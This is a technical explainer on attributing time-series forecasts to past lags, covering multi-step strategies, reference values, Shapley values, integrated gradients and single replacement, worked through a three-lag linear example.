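# Explaining time-series forecasts: attributing predictions to past time steps and asking what-if questions about influential lags

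## What a forecasting model reads and what an explanation of it can say

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the hourly load on a power grid or a shop's daily sales. A forecasting model uses recent values in the series to predict the next ones. For a long time, most of these models were short formulas, and people could see why a forecast was high by looking at the coefficients. Many current models are neural networks with millions of parameters, and looking at those parameters doesn't explain a forecast. Researchers have therefore developed methods that probe a trained model to estimate which past values its forecast depends on. These methods belong to a field called explainable AI, and most were first built to explain classifiers of images or tabular data.

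### Windows, lags and forecast steps

A model's input window is the stretch of past values it reads to make one forecast. Each value in the window is a lag, numbered backwards from the latest observation, which is lag 1. A forecast step is a future time point that the model predicts, and the horizon is the number of steps. Window and horizon sizes vary a lot. In *PAX-TS*, a method for explaining forecasts, Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) used windows of 20 values and horizons of 20 steps. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) explained a model with a window of 512 values and a horizon of 72 steps.

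A window of three is enough to see how things work. Take the model

$$\text{forecast} = 0.6 \times \text{lag 1} + 0.3 \times \text{lag 2} + 0.1 \times \text{lag 3}$$

and suppose the last three observations, oldest first, are 98, 101 and 104. The forecast is 62.4 + 30.3 + 9.8 = 102.5. The series has been climbing by 3 at every step, and yet the forecast lies below the latest value. That's because the weights are positive and add up to 1, which makes the forecast a weighted average that can never leave the range of the window.

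*A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude, 2024) counts a linear model with few inputs as interpretable, since each coefficient shows what its input contributes. It also points out that the same model is a black box to anyone who sees only its outputs. The three-lag model is therefore a useful test case, because an explanation method can treat it as a black box and a person can check the result by hand.

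### Forecasting more than one step ahead

The formula gives one value. The oldest way to get a second is the recursive strategy, which Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, set out alongside its rivals: treat the first forecast as if it were an observation, and run the same model again. The 102.5 becomes the newest input, the 98 drops out of the window, and the second forecast is

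$$0.6 \times 102.5 + 0.3 \times 104 + 0.1 \times 101 = 102.8.$$

To see what this does to the original lags, write the first forecast out in full:

$$0.6\,(0.6 \times \text{lag 1} + 0.3 \times \text{lag 2} + 0.1 \times \text{lag 3}) + 0.3 \times \text{lag 1} + 0.1 \times \text{lag 2}$$

$$= 0.66 \times \text{lag 1} + 0.28 \times \text{lag 2} + 0.06 \times \text{lag 3}.$$

(Lag 1 still means the latest real observation here, whichever step the model is predicting.) A third step follows in the same way.

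| Forecast step | Forecast | Weight on lag 1 | Weight on lag 2 | Weight on lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 102.8 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 102.83 | 0.676 | 0.258 | 0.066 |

The weights differ between rows even though the model and the window are the same. Lag 1 gains weight at the second step because it enters twice, directly and through the first forecast, while lag 3 loses two fifths of its weight. How much lag 3 matters therefore depends on the forecast step.

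Recursion is known to carry errors from one forecast into the next. If the next real value is 104.5 instead of the forecast 102.5, that error alone makes the second forecast wrong by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. From the fourth step onward, the three-lag model uses only its own forecasts as inputs, and Ben Taieb and colleagues expect recursion to do worst in this situation.

The direct strategy trains a separate model for each forecast step, all on the same observed window, so errors no longer carry forward. But because the models are trained independently, a smooth trend can come out as a broken curve. In an explanation, the weights at step 2 may likewise be unrelated to those at step 1. A multi-output model returns the whole horizon at once from a single set of parameters. Ben Taieb and colleagues found that strategies of this type forecast best on the 111 series of the NN5 forecasting competition.

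Most neural networks now use the multi-output arrangement. All nine architectures in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) return every step in one pass. The paper uses the term "direct" for this set-up, so you can't tell from that word alone which arrangement a paper used. One-pass models have no intermediate forecast through which to trace a lag's influence, and an analyst has to measure the influence at each step separately.

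### Autocorrelation and the persistence forecast

Neighbouring values in a series usually resemble each other. Autocorrelation measures by how much: it is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by *k* steps,

$$\rho_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(y_t,\, y_{t-k})}{\text{Var}(y_t)},$$

for a series whose mean and variance stay the same over time.

A high autocorrelation is weak evidence that a lag matters in its own right. Suppose each value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. Values three steps apart then have a correlation of 0.9³, about 0.73, even though the value three steps back affects the present one only through the two values in between. Partial autocorrelation removes the linear influence of the values in between, and for this series it is zero beyond lag 1. Penn State's course page *Time Series & Autocorrelation* recommends it for deciding how many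 lags to put into a linear model. However, both quantities describe the data, and a trained model may still put weight on lag 3.

Strong autocorrelation also makes a very simple forecast hard to beat. The persistence forecast, or naive forecast, predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* places it at one end of a spectrum, with the average of all past values at the other. It assumes that today's value is the best predictor of tomorrow's and that earlier values can be ignored. In the example, the persistence forecast is 104, with a weight of 1 on lag 1 and 0 on the other lags. For strongly seasonal series, a fairer baseline is the seasonal version in the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, which predicts next January's value from last January's.

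Elaborate models can unintentionally end up close to persistence. Kreuzer and colleagues mapped which input steps moved which forecast steps for 60 pairings of a model with a dataset. In 24 pairings, the latest value drove the entire forecast, and their average error was 96% of the naive forecast's. In the 12 pairings with a clear seasonal pattern across the window, the average error was 42% of the naive forecast's. These averages cover quite different datasets, and some series may offer nothing better to rely on than lag 1, so the results don't show that relying on it is a fault.

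### The kinds of model

The three-lag example is an autoregression, a weighted sum of past values, usually with a constant added. The analyst estimates the weights from the series, and they stay fixed from one forecast to the next.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the window one value at a time, oldest first, and updates an internal state at each step. Learned gates control how much of the old state each update keeps and how much of the new value it adds. The influence of lag 20 must persist through 19 more updates to reach the forecast.

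A transformer processes the whole window at once, often split into short patches, and mixes information between positions using attention weights that it computes anew for each input. An old lag can therefore influence the forecast about as directly as a recent one.

Many pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, are transformers too, but they are trained differently. As *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains, developers train such a model on a large and mixed collection of series, and a user then applies it to a new series without re-estimating any parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The review reproduces benchmark results in which each of three zero-shot models had a lower error than every statistical or neural baseline listed. These models needn't be large to perform well. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral*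 (2026) presents a family of models, the largest of which has 209 million parameters and ranks first on three public benchmarks.

Good average scores can hide surprising failures, however. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) tested three prominent pretrained models (Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto) on patterns that should be trivial to forecast almost perfectly, such as steady trends and periodic signals. The models often forecast them poorly. Further training of Chronos-2 improved its forecasts on some patterns and worsened them on others. A good leaderboard ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses the lag any person would pick.

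### Three questions about one forecast

To answer "Which lags drove this prediction?", an analyst can compute an attribution, a number for each lag that measures how much it contributed relative to a reference value representing the lag's absence. In a linear model, the attribution is the lag's weight times the difference between its actual value and its reference value. If the weights aren't visible, the analyst has to estimate the attribution, for example with Shapley values, which average the effect of replacing a lag's reference value with its actual value over every order of replacing the lags. For a given forecast step and choice of reference values, the most influential lag is the one with the largest absolute attribution.

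A what-if query sets a lag to a new value and runs the model once more. Changing lag 1 from 104 to 100 lowers the first forecast from 102.5 to 100.1 and the second from 102.8 to 100.16. The answer is exact for that model. It differs from an attribution, which is zero for any lag that equals its reference value, even if the forecast would respond strongly to a change in that lag.

One can also ask which past would have led to a desired forecast, say 103.1. Raising lag 1 by 1 would do it, as would raising lag 2 by 2, lag 3 by 6, or any number of mixtures, so the question is well defined only if the altered window must also stay as close as possible to the real one. The result is a counterfactual series. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConTex* that attributions look backward while decisions need this forward-looking kind of answer. Their example is a grid operator who wants to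 know how demand must change to avoid a future peak. But the input window holds past values, and nobody can lower yesterday's load, so the answer can serve as advice only while the window is still filling up.

All of this concerns explanations of a single prediction. Arsenault and colleagues call these local explanations and distinguish them from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A portfolio manager who doubts today's forecast wants a local explanation, while a developer choosing inputs for the next version probably wants a global one.

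### The model and the world

An explanation of a forecast mainly describes the model that made it. According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), interpretation methods primarily explain the trained model, secondarily give a glimpse of the training data, and to a much lesser extent show anything about the process that produced the data. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of wet ground, which helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's. A model may use wet ground as a predictor, and a correct attribution will show that it does, even though wetting the ground doesn't cause rain.

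The same holds for lags. If lag 1 is set to 100, the three-lag model predicts 100.1 by arithmetic. But the real next value might not have been lower if the real latest value had been 100, because that depends on what moves the series. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025) similarly warn about policy that standard attributions describe correlations a model uses, which need not be causes.

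Autocorrelation makes the gap wider, and share prices are an extreme case. Suppose the window had been 103.8, 103.9 and 104. The three-lag model would predict 103.95 and the persistence forecast would be 104. If the series usually looks like this and the outcomes are a bit noisy, it would take a great deal of data to tell which formula forecasts better, even though their weights are very different. An attribution would correctly show which of the two nearly interchangeable formulas training happened to produce, but you would learn very little about the series from it.

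Neural networks add another obstacle. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) describes an imaginary researcher who predicts students' maths grades, first with a linear model on one variable and then with a three-layer network on all the variables. The network reduces the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but it is unclear what any of its parameters correspond to in the world.

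Some attribution methods deliberately reflect correlations in the data as well as the model's formula. If the weight on lag 3 were zero, a method could give lag 3 zero attribution because the formula doesn't use it, or give it some credit because it correlates with lags 1 and 2. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is right in general, and a different choice worked better in each of their two real cases, credit risk and biological discovery. For the question of which lags drove a given prediction, the first choice, which is true to the model, seems more natural because a lag that the formula doesn't use can't have affected the prediction.

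### Why methods for classifiers fit badly

A method built for an image classifier explains one output, the label, but a forecast has one output for each step of the horizon. Li and colleagues attribute 72 forecast steps to 128 lags, which gives 9,216 numbers for one prediction. Some methods reduce this number by explaining the mean of the forecast. Kreuzer and colleagues consider that too coarse, since a typical user question in their work, "Why is the forecast of productivity at 15:00 so low?", is about one step. Even in the small example, lag 3 has an average weight of 0.08 over the first two steps, but its weight at each step is different from that average.

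The inputs also cause problems, because many explanation methods change an input and record the effect on the output, assuming that inputs can vary independently. If lag 2 is set to zero, the window becomes 98, 0, 104. The linear model can still handle this window, and its forecast drops to 72.2. A neural network's training data probably contained no such window, so its output there may have little to do with how it treats real ones. García-García and colleagues note that shuffling values or adding random noise causes the same problem, because both break up the autocorrelation. Images share part of this problem, since neighbouring pixels also resemble each other. The columns of a table can be correlated too, but they have no time order to disrupt.

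*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes a more radical objection, that one score per time step is the wrong format because it discards the dependencies between steps. For example, if a model repeats lag 1 after a rise and averages all three lags after a fall, whether lag 3 matters depends on how lag 1 compares with lag 2, and a list of three numbers can't express that. The paper proposes a stricter standard and finds that existing scores, including those designed for time series, fail it by construction. It leaves building a method that passes as an open problem. The objection doesn't apply to the three-lag example with fixed weights, but it is more serious for a transformer, which computes new attention weights for every window.

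## Fixing the forecast step, the unit and the reference value

Before computing any scores, an analyst must decide which output the scores explain, what counts as one input, whether to look at one forecast or many, and which value replaces a missing lag. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed 105 works on attribution and concluded that no method is free of such assumptions. In the three-lag example, using a different reference value changes which lag ranks as most influential, even though the model and the forecast stay the same.

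### What the scores explain

The usual target is a single forecast step, and the ranking of lags can depend heavily on which step it is. *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for the open-source forecasting library Darts, uses a linear model to predict 24 hours of electricity consumption in Zurich from the previous 24. Many lags have their strongest effect on the step exactly one day later, such as step 12 for lag 13 and step 15 for lag 10. Averaging over the horizon would hide this pattern, because each lag is exactly one day before only one of the 24 steps.

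The mean over the horizon is still a sensible target when a decision depends on the total. For example, a firm that buys a week's electricity in advance may not care which day is high. However, a lag that raises some steps and lowers others can score near zero. If the model predicts a range, the analyst must also choose which output to explain, since the lags may affect the upper bound differently from the median.

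A third possible target is the model's error. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, score each input by how much it reduces the squared error of a forecast. Suppose the next value in the example turns out to be 104.5. With every lag set to 100, the three-lag model predicts 100 and its squared error is 4.5² = 20.25. With the real lags, the squared error is 2² = 4. Shapley values split the reduction of 16.25 into 15.6 for lag 1, 1.95 for lag 2 and −1.3 for lag 3. (For a linear model, each score is the lag's weight times its distance from the reference, multiplied by the sum of the two errors, here 4.5 + 2.)

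If the next value is 101 instead, the real lags give a worse forecast than the reference does, and the scores become −1.2, −0.15 and 0.1. Lag 1 pushed the forecast up by the same amount in both cases. Error scores are therefore suited to diagnosing a bad forecast, and nobody can compute them until the actual value is known.

It also helps to check which model the scores explain. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) computes them for a simpler surrogate of the forecasting model, so the scores' accuracy depends on how well the surrogate imitates the original.

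### What counts as one input

With a single series, one lag is the obvious unit. With several variables, the analyst can score a time step across all variables, a variable's whole history, or one variable at one lag. Computing time is a large part of the decision. One of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues use has 14 weather variables and 24 lags, or 336 values. Exact Shapley values would require the model's output for 2³³⁶ combinations of present and missing values. Treating each variable's whole history as one unit reduces this to 2¹⁴ (16,384) combinations.

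Amazon's cloud service offers a similar choice between two kinds of score. According to AWS's *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, "timewise" scores take little computation and show how much a given past day contributed to the forecast for a given future day, but they combine the target series with the other variables. "Fine-grained" scores separate them but take more computation.

Coarse units lose information about timing. Zhao and colleagues built an artificial series whose target depended on one variable early in the window and on another later on. Scoring whole histories identified the right two variables but not when they mattered. Scoring single values identified both the variables and their approximate positions in the window.

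However, coarse units can give steadier results. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) group related variables over stretches of time. For one test sample from each of four datasets, they changed the background data, which supply the replacement values, ten times and compared the resulting importance maps. The grouped scores stayed similar, while those from KernelSHAP, a standard Shapley approximation, varied most. But when Zhao and colleagues ran the grouped method on a version of their artificial series, it placed the two signals at positions 13.0 and 11.5 instead of their true centres, 9 and 17. A coarse map may be steadier partly because it has less detail that can change.

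Scores for different units aren't interchangeable either. Zhao and colleagues gave a model two nearly identical noisy copies of one signal and measured how much its performance fell when it had neither. The two copies together received about that much credit when the units were single values, and about three and a half times as much when the units were whole histories. So adding up a variable's scores over its lags doesn't in general give the score the variable would get as one unit.

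For a strongly autocorrelated series, a block of neighbouring lags is often a better unit than a single lag, because retraining the model may change how lags rank within the block.

### One forecast or an average over many

A lag's score can vary widely between forecasts, so one forecast is a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour. In the Darts tutorial, the score of lag 24 for forecasts 12 hours ahead is −12,329 for the forecast starting at 01:00 and −478 for the one starting three hours later.

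Averaging scores can hide an influential lag, because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, the windows 98, 101, 104 and 102, 99, 96 are mirror images around 100. With a reference of 100, lag 1 contributes +2.4 to the first forecast and −2.4 to the second, so its average score is zero even though it is the most influential lag in both. The usual remedy is to average absolute values, as Darts does in its rankings, but this loses the direction of the effect. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* also lists the mean of squared scores, which gives extra weight to a few large effects, and the median. The median keeps the signs, so it can still hide a lag like this one.

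### Two reference values, two answers

Multiplying each weight by the lag's distance from its reference value gives these attributions for the window 98, 101, 104:

| Reference for every lag | Forecast with all lags at the reference | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +62.4 | +30.3 | +9.8 | Lag 1 |
| 98 (lowest in window) | 98 | +3.6 | +0.9 | 0 | Lag 1 |
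| 100 (assumed long-run mean) | 100 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Lag 1 |
| 104 (last value) | 104 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | Lag 2 |

In every row, the three attributions add up to the difference between the real forecast, 102.5, and the reference forecast. With a reference of 100, they explain why the forecast is 2.5 above the usual level, which is mainly because the latest value is high. With a reference of 104, they explain why the forecast is 1.5 below the latest value. The latest value then equals the reference, so its attribution is zero, and lag 2 pulls the forecast down more than lag 3 does.

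Both answers are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a fault only if a researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the only correct attribution. For example, "lag 1 is the most influential lag" is incomplete without "relative to 100".

### Candidates for the reference value

Zero is a common reference value because it came with the attribution methods. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. For this method, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) advises developers to check that the reference gives an output near zero. An all-zero window passes that check in the three-lag model but is still a poor choice, because any window with values near 100 would get scores of roughly 60, 30 and 10. Those scores mostly repeat the weights and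 show little about today's forecast. Zero makes more sense when it is an ordinary value of the series, as it is for daily price changes. Outside forecasting, *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that zero gave poor attributions in a particle-physics task and that an average of background events did better.

The training mean represents a typical value, and in standardised data it equals zero. It works less well as a reference value for a series with a trend. If sales have grown from 50 to 104, the mean might be 77, and every recent lag will get a positive score just because sales have grown. The median has the same weakness, though a few extreme values affect it less.

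The last value is a natural reference in forecasting. The series might really produce a flat window of 104s, and the three-lag model's forecast for it is the persistence forecast, so the attributions show which lags move the forecast away from persistence. A neural network may not continue a flat window at the same level, so it's worth checking its reference forecast first. The drawback is that lag 1 always scores zero, both in single forecasts and in averages over them, so this reference is a poor choice for testing whether a model merely repeats the latest value.

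Instead of one value, the analyst can draw many references from past data and average the results. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, define both versions. With a single reference $x'$, the output when only the lags in a set $S$ keep their real values is

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}}),$$

and with random references it is the average of this quantity over the draws. For a linear model the average gives the same attributions as the mean does. For other models it may not. Suppose a series spends half its time near 90 and half near 110, and a model adds 5 to its forecast whenever lag 1 exceeds 105. The mean, 100, never triggers the addition, while about half of the random draws do.

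If a model's architecture lets it leave out inputs, no replacement value is needed. SHAPformer, the transformer in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), removes groups of inputs by changing the attention weights.

### How much the choice matters in practice

*Integrated Gradients in Finance*, a 2025 Columbia University study by Jonathan Chen and Pin-Ju Chen, compared six references for integrated gradients: zero, the mean, a random training point, the minimum, the maximum and an artificial extreme. Chen and Chen trained a convolutional network (CNN) and a transformer on 738 months of data, from 1963 to 2024, to predict a stock portfolio's return from five standard market factors. They then compared the scores across three market regimes, which they identified in two ways.

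Changing the reference value could reverse the sign of a factor's score or change the factors' ranking. The minimum gave the steadiest scores across regimes for the transformer. Zero, the mean and the random point were more reliable for the CNN, where the minimum and maximum made sign changes worse.

Steadiness is a weak reason to prefer the minimum, though. No factor can be below its minimum, so a factor that raises the model's output always gets a positive score. If the reference is the mean instead, the factor's score changes sign whenever the factor crosses its mean. The table above shows a small example of the effect, with no negative scores at 98 and no positive ones at 104. Chen and Chen found that the minimum biased scores upwards and the maximum biased them downwards. They also scored factors, not lags, so their preferred references may not apply to a lag-by-lag explanation.

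Chen and Chen recommend averaging over several reasonable references, and *FRInGe* (2026) lists several methods that do something similar. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one odd reference, but the analyst still has to choose which references to include. For the three-lag model, averaging the attributions for 100 and 104 gives +1.2, −0.3 and −0.4, the same as using a reference of 102. Lag 3 now ranks above lag 2, although it didn't under either original reference. It seems better to report the attributions for two meaningful references side by side, each with the question it answers.

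### True to the model or true to the data

All the replacements so far ignore the lags that stay in place. If lag 1 keeps its value of 104 and lag 2 takes a random past value, the window may contain a jump that the series has never made. This is marginal (or interventional) replacement. Conditional replacement draws the missing lags only from values that are plausible given the lags that remain:

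$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,].$$

Marginal and conditional replacement can disagree even about a model as simple as the persistence forecast, which uses only lag 1. Suppose a series has a mean of 100 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, and a window of two lags has lag 2 at 101 and lag 1 at 104. Marginal replacement with the mean gives lag 1 a score of 4 and lag 2 a score of 0. Under conditional replacement, knowing lag 2 raises the best linear guess for lag 1 from 100 to 100.9, so lag 2 adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after lag 1. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45, and lag 1 gets the remaining 3.55. If lag 2 had also been 104, lag 1 would have scored 2.2 and lag 2 would have scored 1.8.

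Chen and colleagues call marginal scores "true to the model". Using a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to their means in order of importance, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear score, because a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in the score when that feature is set to its mean. Marginal scores still give a rejected applicant the information they need, because changing a feature that the bank's model doesn't use won't help.

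The main argument against marginal replacement is that it produces unrealistic windows. Sarpong and Commey warn that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs an explanation method creates.

Conditional scores are "true to the data" and can reveal things that marginal scores miss. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, conditional scores still gave the index some credit because it was correlated with other inputs. This is misleading as a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor notice that a model is indirectly using a sensitive attribute. They also simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores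 did. However, marginal scores did about as well with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional scores took six hours to compute.

Conditional replacement also requires an estimate of how the lags depend on each other, which is hard to get right. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls this the approach's main disadvantage and describes the wider debate as ongoing. The *shapr* software (Jullum and colleagues, 2025) makes the approach easier to try, since it provides several estimators and supports forecasts over several steps.

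Marginal replacement remains the better default for finding which lags drove a prediction. An analyst can make its windows more realistic by using flat windows at a recent level or by replacing whole blocks with real stretches of the past. Conditional replacement is instead suited to finding which parts of the past carry the information the forecast relies on. The two methods agree when the inputs are independent, and switching from prices to price changes often brings a series closer to independence.

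### What current tools do by default

If a user doesn't make these choices, the tool's defaults apply. According to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting*, the reference is the median for numerical inputs and the most common value for categories, and scores may change significantly with a different reference. AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files* offers zero or the mean of the series, although Amazon no longer accepts new customers for the service it documents.

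Nixtla's open-source forecasting library uses integrated gradients by default, with an all-zero reference. Nixtla's *Explainability for Deep Learning Forecasting Models* applies it to monthly airline passenger numbers, where the reference forecast is 396 and the actual forecast is 413. The zeros probably enter after the tutorial's scaling step and so represent a typical level, since a model given two years without passengers would be unlikely to predict 396. The library also gives each lag two scores, one for its value and one for a mask that marks whether the value is available. The tutorial adds them together, and an analyst who reads only the first may miss part of a lag's contribution.

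*Test forecast sensitivity* describes a different approach for Nixtla's TimeGPT model, replacing one variable at a time with its historical average. In an artificial retail example, the formula for demand adds 16 units on promotion days, or about 13.5 relative to the average promotion value. TimeGPT's forecast rose by only 1 unit. The score fairly describes how the model responds to promotions but is a very poor estimate of their effect on demand, a distinction Nixtla also makes in its warning.

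Darts draws its reference values from a background series. By default this is the training series, but the electricity tutorial uses the test week, so people following different examples could get different scores from the same model. Darts' *Shap Explainer for SKLearnModels* notes that its scores assume independent inputs and miss any influence that one lag has through another. This omission matters for someone studying the series, but less for someone studying a single forecast, because the model takes all the lags as fixed numbers.

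### A specification to write down first

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, and its opening items can be settled before choosing a method. For the running example, the specification could be:

- Model and input: the three-lag model, with the window 98, 101, 104 in original units.
- Output: the forecast at step 1, which is 102.5.
- Unit: one lag.
- Scope: this forecast only, keeping the signs of the scores.
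- Reference value: 100 for every lag, the assumed long-run mean, which gives a reference forecast of 100.
- Replacement: marginal, so a missing lag takes the value 100 whatever the other lags are.
- Question: which lags explain why this forecast is 2.5 above the usual level?

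## Scoring lags with gradients, single replacements and the model's internal signals

After writing down the specification, an analyst can start computing scores. Among the methods that need less computation, some differentiate the model, some replace a lag and run the model again, and some use values from the model's inner layers. Differentiating and replacing give identical scores on the three-lag example, but they often give different scores on a neural network, and an analyst can learn something from the difference about how the network combines its lags.

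### Gradients

The gradient of a forecast with respect to a lag is a slope. It measures how much the forecast changes per unit of change in that lag, for a very small change:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f_h(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $x$ is the input window, $x_i$ is lag $i$ and $f_h$ is the forecast for step $h$. In the three-lag model, the gradients at step 1 are the weights, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a neural network, standard software computes the gradients for all lags with one backward pass per forecast step, however long the window is. This is the same calculation that it runs during training.

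A gradient leaves out how far the lag is from its reference value, so it isn't yet an attribution. Lag 1 has a gradient of 0.6 whether it is at 104 or at its usual level. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the lag's value, which is equivalent to using an all-zero reference. Multiplying by the lag's distance from its reference value $x'_i$ works for any reference, and a reference of 100 gives the same +2.4, +0.3 and −0.2 as before.

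In a neural network the slope varies from one window to another, so the slope at the real window may be a poor guide to how the output changed between the reference and that window. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a simple example, a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. A forecasting model could flatten in the same way if it had learned that load never exceeds the grid's capacity, and the lag that raised the forecast to that limit would then score zero.

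### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from the reference window to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_h\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, the analyst picks evenly spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each, averages them and multiplies the result by the lag's distance from its reference. In the counterexample, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

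The scores always add up to the difference between the two forecasts,

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f_h(x) - f_h(x').$$

In the three-lag model the slopes are the same everywhere, so the scores are again +2.4, +0.3 and −0.2, and their sum is 102.5 − 100 = 2.5. For a network, this property can be used to check the arithmetic. If the sum of the scores is far from the total, the calculation used too few points on the line. Passing the check doesn't show that the reference was sensible or that the split between lags was fair.

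According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough for one output. Using 50 points for each step of a 72-step forecast takes 3,600 backward passes. The choice of reference also determines which intermediate windows are fed to the model. If the real window is 98, 101, 104, the midpoint between it and a flat window of 100s is 99, 100.5, 102, which is an ordinary input. With an all-zero reference, the midpoint is 49, 50.5, 52, a level that may not appear in the training data.

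The same paper argues that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of conditions that do single out the method. The sum property holds regardless of this dispute.

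A more awkward problem is that gradients also measure slopes in directions the data never take. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* uses an artificial series in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. One model forecasts from the latest value alone. Another adds a term that is zero whenever the series follows this rule, so the two models agree on every window the series can produce. All four gradient methods tested gave the older lag a score of zero in the first model and between 0.20 and 0.25 in the second. Whether the nonzero score is a mistake depends on the question. The second model's forecast would change if someone changed the older lag alone, but the series never produces a window with that change.

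### Replacing one lag at a time

Single replacement, which many papers call occlusion or ablation, needs no gradients at all. The analyst sets one lag to its reference value, runs the model and records how much the forecast has changed:

$$R_i = f_h(x) - f_h(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i).$$

Replacing lag 1 in the three-lag model with the reference value of 100 gives 60 + 30.3 + 9.8 = 100.1, which is 2.4 below the real forecast. Replacing only lag 2 gives 102.2, a difference of 0.3, and replacing only lag 3 gives 102.7, a difference of −0.2. These three differences equal the lags' integrated gradients.

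Replacing one lag at a time works on any model an analyst can run, including one behind a web service. It takes one run for the original window and one for each lag, so a window of 512 values takes 513 runs. Every run returns the whole horizon, so the number of runs is the same whether the horizon has one step or 72.

Single replacement and integrated gradients agree for any model that adds up a separate function of each lag, including every linear model. If they disagree, either the effect of one lag depends on the value of another, or integrated gradients used too few points on the line, so it's worth checking the sum of the scores first. Two toy models illustrate the first cause, both with lag 1 at 104, lag 2 at 101 and a reference of 100.

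| Model | Change from reference forecast | Integrated gradients: lag 1, lag 2 | Single replacement: lag 1, lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of lag 1 and lag 2 | +1 | 0, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Higher of lag 1 and lag 2 | +4 | +4, 0 | +3, 0 |

When the forecast is the lower of the two lags, resetting either one pulls it down to 100, so each lag gets credit for the whole change and the credits add up to twice that change. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to lag 2, because lag 2 is the lower value all along the line from the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* discusses almost the same case and notes that Shapley values would split the credit equally. It calls preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

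When the forecast is the higher of the two lags, resetting lag 1 lowers it only to 101, the value of lag 2, so the scores miss one unit of credit. If both lags are 104, resetting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they raise the forecast by 4. Neighbouring values in an autocorrelated series are often nearly equal, so if a network can use one in place of another, every lag may look unimportant when reset alone.

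Leung, Rooke and colleagues designed WinIT to address this problem (*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, 2023). WinIT scores a value by measuring the effect of removing it and everything after it, then subtracting the effect of removing only what came after it. It fills the gaps with samples from a second model trained to continue the series from its earlier values. As a simpler example, if removed values are set to 100 and the forecast is the higher of two lags, both at 104, removing lag 1 alone has no effect and removing both lowers the forecast by 4. Lag 2 therefore scores 4 and lag 1 scores 0. This restores the missing credit but gives all of it to the older copy, so the method favours the point where a signal first appeared.

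For classifiers that update their output at every time step, WinIT was good at locating the spike in artificial data where a spike in one series switches the label after a delay. It scored 0.996 out of 1, compared with 0.421 for integrated gradients. A variant of single replacement scored 0.944 without the delay but only 0.005 with it. This drop is probably due more to the delay than to near-copies. A forecaster with a fixed window avoids the problem because the analyst can measure a lag's effect at every later forecast step.

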